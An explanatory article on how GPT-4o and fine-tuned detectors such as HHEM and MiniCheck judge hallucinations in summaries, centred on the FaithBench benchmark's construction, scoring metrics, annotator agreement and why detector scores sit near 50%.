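# GPT-4o as a judge of hallucinations in summaries, and the limits on the accuracy of automated detectors

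## How does a language model judge a summary, and how is the judge itself scored?

People often use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarize documents. The summaries usually read well, but some contain statements that the document does not support. Checking every summary by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers and companies often use software instead. Some use a small model built for the purpose, while others give a general-purpose model the document and the summary and ask whether the two agree. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, became a common choice for the second approach. It scored about 56% on FaithBench, a collection of deliberately hard cases where guessing scores 50%. The meaning of that score depends on what counts as an error, what the judge receives and returns, and how researchers calculate the percentage.

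### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean either text that is false about the world or text that departs from the material the model was given. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains both senses and uses the second. For example, if a passage says that water has a smell, a summary that says water is odorless is right about water but still contains a hallucination, because it contradicts the passage.

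A hallucination here is any content in a summary that its source does not support, even if it is true. Agreement with the source is called faithfulness, as distinct from factuality, which is agreement with the world. A summary that accurately repeats an article's errors is therefore faithful but not factual. This distinction makes the task difficult for a language model, because it has to judge the summary against the source even when the source conflicts with what the model learned in training.

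Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source. In one of FaithBench's short examples, "I ate the pizza" becomes "I tossed away the pizza." Extrinsic hallucinations add something that the source neither states nor implies, as when "I ordered a pizza from downstairs" becomes "The pizza is yummy." Some errors are harder to spot because every piece comes from the source. In another example, the goldfish in the passage weigh 1 pound and are up to 30 cm long, while the koi weigh up to 2 pounds and are 2 meters long. The summary lists koi at 1 pound and 2 meters, so a check that only looks for those numbers in the passage would miss the error.

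FaithBench has separate labels for additions that readers would accept and those that people disagree about. "Unwanted" marks a clear and unwelcome hallucination. "Benign" marks a clear one that a reader would accept, such as supplying the first name Joe when the passage mentions only President Biden. "Questionable" marks a disputed case, such as saying a train was "almost 3 hours" late when it was 2 hours 45 minutes late. Bao and colleagues use "extrinsic" only for unwanted additions that are also not factual. True additions are usually labeled "benign."

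### Fine-tuned detectors

A detector is an automatic system that labels a summary, or a single claim in it, as faithful or hallucinated. Fine-tuned detectors are fairly small language models trained further for this task. A widely used one is Vectara's HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. According to its model card, *hallucination_evaluation_model*, the first version began as DeBERTa, a Microsoft model for analyzing text. Vectara trained it on pairs of texts labeled for whether the first implies the second, and then on examples labeled for factual consistency.

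The user supplies the source and the summary as a pair, in that order, and HHEM returns a score between 0 (hallucinated) and 1 (consistent). Vectara suggests treating any score below a threshold of 0.5 as a likely hallucination. For the source "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink" and the summary "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub," the first version of HHEM returned 0.61. The summary passes at 0.5 but would fail at 0.7, and either verdict is defensible, because the man buys a drink in the source but is never described drinking it. A higher threshold catches more hallucinations but also rejects more faithful summaries.

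The score's reliability depends on how the model was trained. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* describes a passage about the film *Boyhood* that names neither the director nor the writer, and a summary that names both. The first open version of HHEM scored the summary at 0.98, or almost perfectly consistent, while version 2.1 scored it at 0.26.

Training data is hard to come by, because people have to find and label real errors. Tang, Laban and Durrett made their own for the family of detectors in *MiniCheck* (2024). They started with a claim written by a person and had GPT-3.5 split it into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish the fact only when read together, and then a document containing all of these sentences. This document supports the claim. Leaving out one sentence gave a nearly identical document that probably does not, and GPT-4 checked that the fact no longer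 followed. A small model trained on such pairs has to learn to combine sentences, because matching words will not distinguish the two documents. The training set had about 14,000 synthetic examples, some of which started from real documents instead of claims, and 21,000 examples from an existing dataset. The best MiniCheck model roughly equaled GPT-4 on the researchers' own benchmark at a four-hundredth of the cost.

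Many small detectors also limit input length. The first HHEM takes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for source and summary together. A common workaround is to cut a long document into chunks, check the claim against each chunk, and accept the claim if any chunk supports it. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) shows that the detector becomes more likely to reject a correct claim when the claim draws on distant parts of a document, because no single chunk may contain enough to support it.

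### Model judges

A model judge, also called LLM-as-a-judge, is a general language model prompted to act as a detector or evaluator, without special training. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) introduced a prompt that later researchers used with GPT-4o on FaithBench. The prompt begins with an instruction to decide whether a summary is consistent with an article, and defines consistency as "all information in the summary is supported by the article." The article and the summary come next, followed by a request for a yes or a no. In a second version, the model must explain its reasoning step by step before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

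The researcher still has to convert the reply into a label. Luo and colleagues counted only a firm statement of consistency as a yes, and treated "partially consistent" and "mostly consistent" as a no. Both of their prompts are zero-shot, meaning they contain no worked examples. The team also tried few-shot prompts, which contain several, but found that the results changed with the number, order and labels of the examples, and left few-shot prompting for later work.

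Their judge was a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. With the step-by-step prompt, it passed more than 95% of the consistent summaries in five of six datasets but missed many of the inconsistent ones. For example, an article reported that welfare recipients "made up half of" a rental company's income, and ChatGPT passed a summary that dropped the words "half of." Luo and colleagues suspected that close overlap in wording was misleading the model. They also noticed that ChatGPT often gave its verdict before its explanation, in which case the reasoning cannot have helped it reach the verdict.

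### Whole summaries and single claims

Both kinds of detector can check the whole summary at once (summary-wise) or one statement at a time (claim-wise). Suppose a news item reads: "The council voted on Tuesday to close the Hill Road library in June. The building needs a new roof. The mayor voted against the closure." A model summarizes it: "The council will close the Hill Road library in June because the building needs a new roof, and the mayor backed the decision."

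A summary-wise judge receives both texts and returns one verdict, which should be "no." For a claim-wise check, a language model first splits the summary into claims, and the detector then compares each claim with the source:

| Claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The council will close the Hill Road library in June. | Supported |
| The building needs a new roof. | Supported |
| The roof is the reason for the closure. | Unsupported (extrinsic) |
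| The mayor backed the decision. | Unsupported (intrinsic) |

Godbole and Jia adopt the strict rule that a text is supported only if all its claims are, so this summary fails. Checking each claim also shows where the errors are, which a single "no" for the whole summary does not.

It brings problems of its own, though. A careless split might produce the first two claims and lose the "because" that joined them, and the invented reason for the closure would then go unchecked. A claim that begins with "he" or "it" may make no sense alone. And small error rates add up. If a detector wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and these mistakes are independent of each other, a faithful summary with ten claims has only a 60% chance of passing. Which method works better is therefore something to measure, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*,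 did by running the same detectors both ways. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model write from documents that a search has found.)

### Scoring the judge

To score a detector, researchers run it on summaries that people have already labelled and compare the verdicts. Two rates describe the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated summaries that the detector flags.
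- Specificity is the share of faithful summaries that the detector passes.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the human labels, and it can be high even for a useless judge. Suppose that 10 of 100 summaries are hallucinated and a judge labels all 100 as faithful. It is right about the 90 faithful ones, so its plain accuracy is 90%. Its specificity is 100% and its sensitivity is 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A judge that tossed a coin for each summary would also have a balanced accuracy of 50% on average.

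Many papers report macro-F1 as well. The F1 score for one class, say the hallucinated summaries, combines precision (how many of the flagged summaries really are hallucinated) with recall (how many of the hallucinated summaries the judge flagged). In terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the same score computed for the faithful class. Unlike balanced accuracy, it changes with the proportion of hallucinated summaries in the test. The table compares the judge that passes everything with a better one that flags 70% of hallucinated summaries and passes 80% of faithful ones.

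| Judge | Hallucinated summaries per 100 | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 10 | 90% | 50% | 47% |
| Passes everything | 50 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Better judge | 10 | 79% | 75% | 64% |
| Better judge | 50 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With 10 hallucinated summaries in the test, the useless judge scores highest on plain accuracy. The better judge's macro-F1 rises by 11 points when the mix of hallucinated and faithful summaries changes, even though the judge is the same.

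GPT-4o produced a result very close to the first row in tests described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Google researchers were choosing judges for a benchmark of long answers based on documents. They tried seven prompt templates and compared the verdicts with human labels. With one template, GPT-4o had a plain accuracy of 83.7% but passed 98.4% of the responses that the documents did not support. Its balanced accuracy works out at almost exactly 50%. With another template, named for the JSON data format, the same model's plain accuracy fell to 80.5% while its balanced accuracy rose to about 75%. Jacovi and colleagues selected prompts by macro-F1, which was also higher with the JSON template (70%, compared with 47%).

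Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy can favor different judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for safety violations in which 8.3% of the responses were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable responses, while another caught 57% and passed 92%. Plain accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 all favored the second judge, but balanced accuracy favored the first, by 81% to 75%. The paper recommends balanced accuracy because it gives both classes equal weight, however rare one is. Balanced accuracy also stays the same if faithful summaries are treated as the "positive" class, as in FaithBench, because this only swaps sensitivity and specificity.

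Balanced accuracy still doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes more often. On one dataset of expert questions, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. A version of MiniCheck had nearly the opposite rates and the same balanced accuracy. A hospital worried about invented symptoms would prefer MiniCheck because it caught more unsupported claims, while a news site worried about needless corrections would prefer GPT-4 Turbo because it flagged fewer supported ones.

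### GPT-4o as a judge

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 as a single model for text, images and sound. According to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), Zheng and colleagues had already made the first systematic study of language models as judges and found GPT-4, a predecessor of GPT-4o, promising as an evaluator of free-form text. GPT-4o was also cheap enough to run over thousands of summaries, and any developer could call it from their own software through OpenAI's API. The company Galileo used it as the only judge for its Hallucination Index, and Google's FACTS Grounding used it as one of three. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 134 studies that used model judges, and GPT-4o was the most common judge, with 34 studies.

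GPT-4o is being phased out. Google's team had replaced it as a judge by December 2025, when *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) listed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judges for the new version of the grounding test. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), but kept it available to developers through its API, which offers dated versions called snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the original May 2024 snapshot. Two later snapshots still work in early December 2026, but OpenAI plans to shut them down on January 14, 2027 and recommends a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, in their place. GPT-5 is due to be shut down even sooner, on December 11.

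These dates matter for research because a score applies only to the version of the judge that was tested. When Vectara ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as judges on a public dataset, precision and recall were nearly the reverse of what an earlier paper had reported with the same prompt template. Vectara suspected that OpenAI had updated the models in between. Vectara sells a competing detector, so it has an interest in this claim. Still, after January most researchers will be unable to rerun GPT-4o to check its published scores.

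## Why did GPT-4o score near 50% on FaithBench?

GPT-4o scored 56% on FaithBench because it labeled nearly every summary as free of hallucinations, including most of those in which people had found one. Bao and colleagues also made the test hard on purpose by looking for summaries on which existing detectors, including GPT-4o, gave conflicting results.

### Picking the hard cases

The passages come from a leaderboard that Vectara started in 2023 to compare how often language models hallucinate. Vectara gives every model the same articles to summarize and reports the percentage of summaries that HHEM flags. The first version used about 1,000 articles. Vectara later switched to more than 7,700 articles, many of them longer and harder, because the best models had similar scores. FaithBench uses the first version, which already included summaries by dozens of models.

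Most of the FaithBench passages are short, with a median length of 184 words. They come from older research datasets, mainly collections of news stories and fact-checking material. Some are easy to misread. One passage describes two unrelated works called "Hourglass", a song by the electronic duo Disclosure and an album by the singer James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary wrongly placed the song on the album. Another passage describes the drummer Brad Wilk, shortens the name of his band Rage Against the Machine to "Rage", and then adds a sentence about a German metal band actually called Rage. Mistral-7B's summary included a claim that the passage had an error, although the sentence about the German band was correct.

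Bao and colleagues took summaries by ten models from eight families. They usually chose the smallest model in a family's latest generation, because more people use the cheaper models. To find hard cases, they used five detectors: HHEM-2.1-Open, two Google models called True-NLI and TrueTeacher, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. According to Tamber and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, the two judges used the step-by-step version of the prompt by Luo and colleagues. A summary counted as "challenging" if the detectors' verdicts on it conflicted. Bao and colleagues reasoned that software already catches obvious hallucinations, so their annotators' time was better spent on the rest.

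FaithBench, however, selected whole passages rather than single summaries. It included a passage if at least 7 of its 10 summaries were challenging, and kept all ten so that every model could be compared on the same texts. All five detectors could therefore have agreed on up to three summaries of each passage.

At first, 115 passages qualified. A trial run with 30 summaries showed that many sports stories used European sporting terms the annotators did not know, and that some passages contradicted themselves because of how earlier researchers had assembled them. The team then inspected every passage and kept 80. It later dropped five more that contained stray captions or advertisements, which left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

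### Labeling the summaries

Eleven people labeled the summaries, about half of them graduate students and half machine learning engineers. Half of the eleven had published research on hallucinations at major conferences. At least two of them read each summary, and usually a third did too. They marked every stretch of the summary that the passage did not support, chose a label for it, and wrote their reason. To help them search, the annotation software highlighted the sentences in the passage closest in meaning to the text they had selected.

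The table gives an example of each label. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) later criticized the example labeled consistent.

| Label | What the passage says | What the summary says | Annotators' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | This is the 46th year of the Booker Prize. | The passage is about the 2014 shortlist. | They all accepted the sentence. |
| Benign | It names the director and the writers of *Finding Dory*. | *Finding Dory* is a film. | The passage never calls it a film, but a reader can infer this. |
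| Questionable | Police said that inquiries into a crash were ongoing. | Police are currently conducting inquiries. | The summary moves a past event into the present. |
| Unwanted (intrinsic) | In 2016 Sheryl Lee completed the revival of *Twin Peaks* (2017). | She returned to her role in 2017. | 2017 is when the show came out. |
| Unwanted (extrinsic) | China and other countries had 77,984 confirmed cases by February 22, 2020. | These were cases of "the disease." | The passage does not mention a disease. |

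It is hard to say whether this hallucination is benign or unwanted. Most readers would know that 77,984 cases across China in February 2020 were cases of COVID-19, just as they would know that *Finding Dory* is a film. By the benchmark's definition, an extrinsic hallucination should also be untrue, but the detail about COVID-19 is true.

Ding and colleagues reused many of the passages in their own benchmark. They argue that FaithBench defines "benign" and "questionable" too vaguely for people to apply the labels consistently, and they list four sentences that they would label differently. One is the Booker sentence, because a reader needs outside knowledge to work out that the 46th year was 2014. Another says that a golfer tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one, but the record in the passage was for five holes-in-one by all the players in a day. Two of four annotators called the sentence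 questionable and one called it benign, although it is plainly wrong. In a third case, the passage reports Turkey's claim that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace," and the summary says the airspace was Syrian. Ding and colleagues call this sentence ambiguous, but all the annotators marked it as unwanted, and their reading of "its" as Turkey's seems more natural.

Four examples are too few to show how common such problems are. The scoring also uses only two classes, so not every label change would affect GPT-4o's score. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that any annotator had put on any part of it, ranking the labels from best to worst as consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted. They then counted consistent and benign summaries as faithful, and questionable and unwanted ones as hallucinated. Three of the four changes that Ding and colleagues propose would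 leave the sentence in the same class. The fourth concerns a summary that calls a factory explosion in July 2013 the plant's most recent one. Its label would change from questionable to something close to benign, and so from hallucinated to faithful.

Under this rule, a summary counted as hallucinated if even one annotator objected to it. Of the 750 summaries, 501 (67%) counted as hallucinated.

### How far the annotators agreed

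Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that allows for the agreement people would reach by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people each sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. Because 14 of their 20 answers fall in the same category, they would disagree only about 44% of the time by chance. They actually disagreed 40% of the time, so alpha is only about 0.1. Social scientists commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

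The FaithBench annotators worked in two rounds. In the first they worked alone, and alpha was as low as 0 in some cases. In the second they discussed their disagreements, though anyone who felt confident could keep their original label. Agreement afterwards depended on which labels the calculation included:

| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
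| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

Bao and colleagues take the poor first round as a sign that even experienced people overlook hallucinations. This is plausible, since an annotator who missed a changed date will usually accept the correction once a colleague points it out. But discussion also raises alpha when one person simply persuades another, so 0.749 does not measure how well two new annotators would agree working separately.

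The lowest figure is also the most relevant to the detectors' scores. FaithBench's scoring draws the line between benign and questionable, the two labels that caused the most dispute. FaithBench reports no alpha for that exact split. The nearest comparison is the 0.582 in the last row of the table, which is below the level at which social scientists would draw even tentative conclusions.

### What the detectors scored

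Bao and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the simple yes-or-no prompt by Luo and colleagues and with a chain-of-thought prompt from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark. They also tested o1-mini and o3-mini, two smaller OpenAI models that reason at length before answering, and RAGAS and TruLens, two programs that check a summary piece by piece.

The paper reports balanced accuracy and macro-F1. Since 501 summaries count as hallucinated and 249 as faithful, we can use those two scores to estimate how many of each kind a detector got right. The last two columns show these estimates.

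| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated summaries flagged | Faithful summaries passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 62.31% | 47% | 78% |
| o1-mini, simple prompt | 61.17% | 26% | 96% |
| TruLens | 61.14% | 34% | 88% |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 58.87% | 21% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 56.18% | 16% | 96% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.27% | 17% | 93% |
| TrueTeacher | 52.87% | 15% | 91% |
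| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought prompt | 52.19% | 5% | 99% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 51.98% | 9% | 95% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4o flagged about 80 of the 501 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged about 9 of the 249 faithful ones. Its flags were usually correct, but it missed most of the hallucinated summaries. The fine-tuned detectors did no better. All of them, including several that the table leaves out, scored between 48.7% and 55.3%.

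Disputed cases explain only a minority of the misses. For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed as consistent. The MiniCheck models were the main exception. They caught more hallucinations but rejected many more faithful summaries, so their balanced accuracy was also between 50% and 55%.

A sample record that Bao and colleagues released with the data illustrates what the detectors missed. The passage gives the box-office takings of the film *Poseidon* and a budget of $160 million, which Mistral-7B's summary calls the "production budget." Two annotators marked the word "production" as unwanted, because a film's budget can also include distribution and advertising. GPT-4o and every other detector in the record passed the summary, though one version of HHEM gave it only 0.53. Since the detectors agreed, this summary was probably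 not one of the challenging ones and was included with the other summaries of its passage. A careful editor might well object to the extra word, but it is understandable that a model asked for a yes or no let it through.

The chain-of-thought prompt lowered the scores of all four OpenAI models the researchers tested: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini. They suggest that models may hallucinate while reasoning and mislead themselves. That explanation fits poorly with the results for o1-mini and o3-mini, which beat GPT-4o with either prompt. The wording of the prompt may matter more, as it did in Google's tests of its FACTS templates. When Tamber and colleagues later ran GPT-4o on part of FaithBench with the JSON template from FACTS, it did better than with the step-by-step prompt by Luo and colleagues.

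RAGAS, which had the best score, also used GPT-4o, so the 56% and the 62% are results for the same model used in two ways. Checking claim by claim raised the share of hallucinated summaries that GPT-4o flagged from 16% to 47%, but it also wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the faithful ones.

RAGAS was much worse at showing where the errors were. When Bao and colleagues scored the detectors on single sentences, RAGAS fell to 49.96%, no better than guessing, and TruLens fell to 50.08%. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which counted a sentence as passed if the program had not explicitly checked it. GPT-4o with the simple prompt also fell, to 52.47%. A MiniCheck model scored highest, at 58.39%.

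### The preprint and the published paper

Some accounts of FaithBench give lower figures because they rely on the first version of the paper, a preprint from October 2024. It covered 660 summaries and reported a best balanced accuracy of 58%, and its abstract said that "even the best" detectors were near 50%. In the version published in April 2025, at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Bao and colleagues say this only of "most" detectors. The new wording is fairer, since 62% is well above chance, but Tamber and colleagues still repeated the older claim in May 2025.

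Vectara employed many of the FaithBench researchers, and it could benefit if customers stop trusting GPT-4o as a judge. When it launched HHEM-2.1 in 2024, Vectara advertised it as more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and criticized model judges as slow, expensive and unreliable. But on FaithBench, HHEM-2.1 scored about one point below GPT-4o with the simple prompt, and the free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, scored about four points below it. The company's interest is a reason to check how the cases were chosen, but the researchers published poor results for their own product.

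### GPT-4o as a summarizer

GPT-4o was also one of the ten models whose summaries the annotators labeled, and it did well as a summarizer. The table shows the percentage of each model's 75 summaries that contained a hallucination, first counting only unwanted ones and then including the milder labels.

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
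| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% | 55% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 67% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% | 64% | 69% |
| Phi-3-mini | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Command-R | 68% | 84% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 79% | 85% |

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo differ by three summaries in the first column, too few to say which is better. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the most summaries with no marked text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place if only unwanted hallucinations count, but falls to seventh if benign ones count too, because the worst hallucination in 21% of its summaries was benign. A company that wants summaries with some helpful background might prefer Claude to a model that ranks above it in the last column.

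The ranking broadly matches Vectara's leaderboard, which uses HHEM. It differs somewhat from Galileo's Hallucination Index, which used GPT-4o as its judge and rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best proprietary model.

These hallucination rates are far higher than a user would normally see, because the researchers chose passages whose summaries gave detectors trouble. GPT-4o's low rate also doesn't show how well it can judge, since writing a faithful summary is a different task from noticing one wrong word in someone else's. On these passages, GPT-4o was among the best of the ten models at writing faithful summaries, but as a judge it missed about five in six of the hallucinated ones.

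## Does a score near 50% mean that the judge is guessing?

GPT-4o was not guessing on FaithBench. It flagged few summaries, but nearly all of those contained hallucinations. Its score also depended on how the researchers chose the summaries and turned the annotators' labels into correct answers.

### Recovering the verdicts from the scores

GPT-4o's sensitivity and specificity on FaithBench are reconstructed from the balanced accuracy (56.18%) and macro-F1 (39.93%) that Bao and colleagues published for the simple prompt, along with the counts of 501 hallucinated and 249 faithful summaries.

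Let s be the sensitivity and p the specificity. Balanced accuracy is their average, so:

(s + p) ÷ 2 = 0.5618, and therefore p = 1.1236 − s

GPT-4o made 501s correct flags, missed 501(1 − s) hallucinated summaries and raised 249(1 − p) false alarms. Putting these into the F1 formula gives one score for each class:

F1 for hallucinated summaries = 1002s ÷ (501s + 501 + 249(1 − p))

F1 for faithful summaries = 498p ÷ (249p + 249 + 501(1 − s))

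The average of these two scores must be 0.3993. Replacing p with 1.1236 − s gives an equation in s alone. The only solution that keeps both rates between 0 and 100% is s of about 0.16 and p of about 0.96. This means GPT-4o correctly flagged 80 summaries and wrongly flagged 9. Those counts reproduce both published scores to the last digit.

The same method works for other detectors. For MiniCheck-DeBERTa and HHEM-1, the equations have two solutions, but only the one in the table gives whole numbers of summaries.

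| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated summaries flagged | Faithful summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 56.18% | 80 of 501 (16%) | 9 of 249 (4%) |
| GPT-4o, FACTS chain-of-thought prompt | 52.19% | 26 of 501 (5%) | 2 of 249 (1%) |
| MiniCheck-DeBERTa | 55.21% | 350 of 501 (70%) | 148 of 249 (59%) |
| HHEM-1 | 48.70% | 150 of 501 (30%) | 81 of 249 (33%) |

Balanced accuracy equals 50% plus half the gap between the last two columns, so a detector scores 50% whenever it flags hallucinated and faithful summaries at the same rate. HHEM-1 does look like it is guessing, since it flagged faithful summaries slightly more often than hallucinated ones. MiniCheck-DeBERTa scored within a point of GPT-4o but flagged 498 summaries to GPT-4o's 89.

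If GPT-4o had picked its 89 summaries at random, about 59 would have been hallucinated. It would pick 80 or more hallucinated summaries by luck less than once in 100,000 tries. This estimate treats the summaries as independent, which is not quite right because each passage has ten summaries, but the margin is large. Even the 52% score with the chain-of-thought prompt is unlikely to be luck. There, 26 of GPT-4o's 28 flags were correct, and a random choice would do that well about once in a thousand tries.

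GPT-4o's flags were therefore much more informative than its passes. Overall, 67% of the summaries were hallucinated. The share was 90% among those that GPT-4o flagged with the simple prompt and 64% among the 661 that it passed. An editor using GPT-4o on these summaries would do well to check everything it flagged, but would learn almost nothing from a pass.

Flagging so rarely also limits the score. A judge that flags only 89 of these summaries can't have a balanced accuracy above 58.9%, even if every flag is correct, because it must miss at least 412 of the 501 hallucinated ones. GPT-4o scored 56.18%, not far below that limit. Its main weakness was low sensitivity, which a judge can raise by flagging more readily. This improves balanced accuracy only if the extra flags catch a larger share of the hallucinated summaries than of the faithful ones.

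Judges with nearly the same high score can also make different kinds of errors. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested judges on 2,675 responses that other models had written from source documents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 82.65%. Perplexity Decider, a cheaper "decision model" that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text, had 82.66%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the others, while Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

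Suppose a company runs both GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider on 2,000 responses, of which 200 contain hallucinations. At these rates, GPT-6 Sol would catch 188 of the 200 and raise about 518 false alarms, while Perplexity Decider would catch 137 and raise about 58. GPT-6 Sol errs toward flagging too much, the opposite of GPT-4o on FaithBench, so not all OpenAI models or model judges pass too much.

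### How picking disputed cases lowers a score

GPT-4o was one of the five detectors whose disagreements determined which passages went into FaithBench. Selecting passages this way can make a good detector look poor. If five detectors were each right 80% of the time on both hallucinated and faithful summaries, and their mistakes were independent, their verdicts on 1,000 summaries would split as shown in the table.

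| Split of the verdicts | Summaries per 1,000 | Accuracy of each detector on them |
|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 328 | 99.9% |
| Four to one | 416 | 79% |
| Three to two | 256 | 56% |

All five are right on 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, of the summaries, and all five are wrong on almost none. A researcher who keeps only the summaries without a unanimous verdict therefore throws away nearly a third of the set, and every detector was right about almost all of that third. On the remaining 672, each detector's accuracy is:

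(0.8 − 0.8⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵) = 0.472 ÷ 0.672 = 70%

The drop is larger if the researcher keeps only three-to-two splits. Three of the five detectors are right on 80% of these, and two are right on the other 20%. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56%. The score has fallen by 24 points even though the detectors are as good as before.

This matches GPT-4o's 56% only by coincidence. Real detectors tend to make the same mistakes, because they learned from similar text and the same features of a summary mislead them. FaithBench also kept whole passages, so some of its summaries had unanimous verdicts. The paper does not report how often the verdicts split three to two or four to one, but the sample record that Bao and colleagues released with the data includes each detector's verdict, so anyone with the full dataset could probably count the splits.

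The published scores allow a rough check without the full dataset. Apart from the GPT models, three detectors were used to select the summaries. Reconstructing their verdicts from the scores gives 22 flags for True-NLI, 56 for HHEM-2.1-Open and 98 for TrueTeacher, or 176 in total. Each of the 75 passages had at least seven disputed summaries, which makes at least 525, and a summary needed at least one flag to be disputed. If selection and scoring used the same verdicts, at least 349 of the disputed summaries were flagged only by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo or both.

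GPT-4o flagged few summaries, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably the only detector to flag the summary in many of these cases. The other four detectors would then have agreed that the summary had no hallucinations, and they would often have been wrong, since annotators found hallucinations in most of the summaries. In the imaginary example, a majority of four is wrong less than 2% of the time. The real detectors seem to have missed the same hallucinations, which the example assumes does not happen.

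### Did detectors outside the selection do better?

A more direct test for a selection effect is to compare the detectors used to select the summaries with detectors that weren't. In the imaginary example, a sixth detector that was also right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes were independent of the other five's, would still score 80% on the disputed summaries. If selection alone explained the low scores on FaithBench, detectors that weren't used in the selection should have scored much higher than those that were.

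Most other detectors did no better than GPT-4o. The MiniCheck models and AlignScore, all fine-tuned detectors, scored between 50% and 55%. GPT-4 Turbo almost matched GPT-4o, at 55.96% with the simple prompt, and even o1-mini reached only 61%. These results suggest that many of the summaries are hard for detectors in general to judge.

Tamber and colleagues later ran several model judges on FaithBench and three other collections of summaries, using the step-by-step prompt that had helped to select the FaithBench passages. GPT-4o scored 20 points lower on FaithBench than its average on the other three. The drops for o3-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, which had no part in the selection, were 17, 19 and 23 points. GPT-4o's drop falls within that range, which suggests that the selection was not especially unfair to it.

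Tamber and colleagues warn that the detectors used for selection may have scored lower than they otherwise would when judging whole summaries. An effect of a few points could easily go unnoticed in this comparison, because the other models also differ from GPT-4o in how well they handle each collection. But such an effect seems unlikely to explain most of a 20-point drop that the other models share.

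The low scores of outside detectors do not prove that selection had no effect on them. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when researchers use one language model to pick hard test items for others. Using 18 models and four datasets, they trained simple classifiers on each model's internal representations of the items and removed the items that these classifiers usually got right.

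One of the datasets, MNLI, tests whether a model can tell if one text implies another, which is close to judging whether a passage supports a summary. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on all of MNLI. On the items left after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores also fell for models not used in the filtering, because many of the same items were difficult for them. The model used for the filtering usually fell furthest, dropping several places in the ranking.

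Phang and colleagues had the correct labels and removed the examples that a model got right. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which detectors disagreed, before anyone had labeled them, so they did not directly select GPT-4o's mistakes. That should make FaithBench fairer to GPT-4o than a set filtered against it. But the MNLI results show that filtering with some models can also remove examples that are easy for other models. A low score on a filtered set is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on ordinary summaries, even if that model wasn't used in the filtering.

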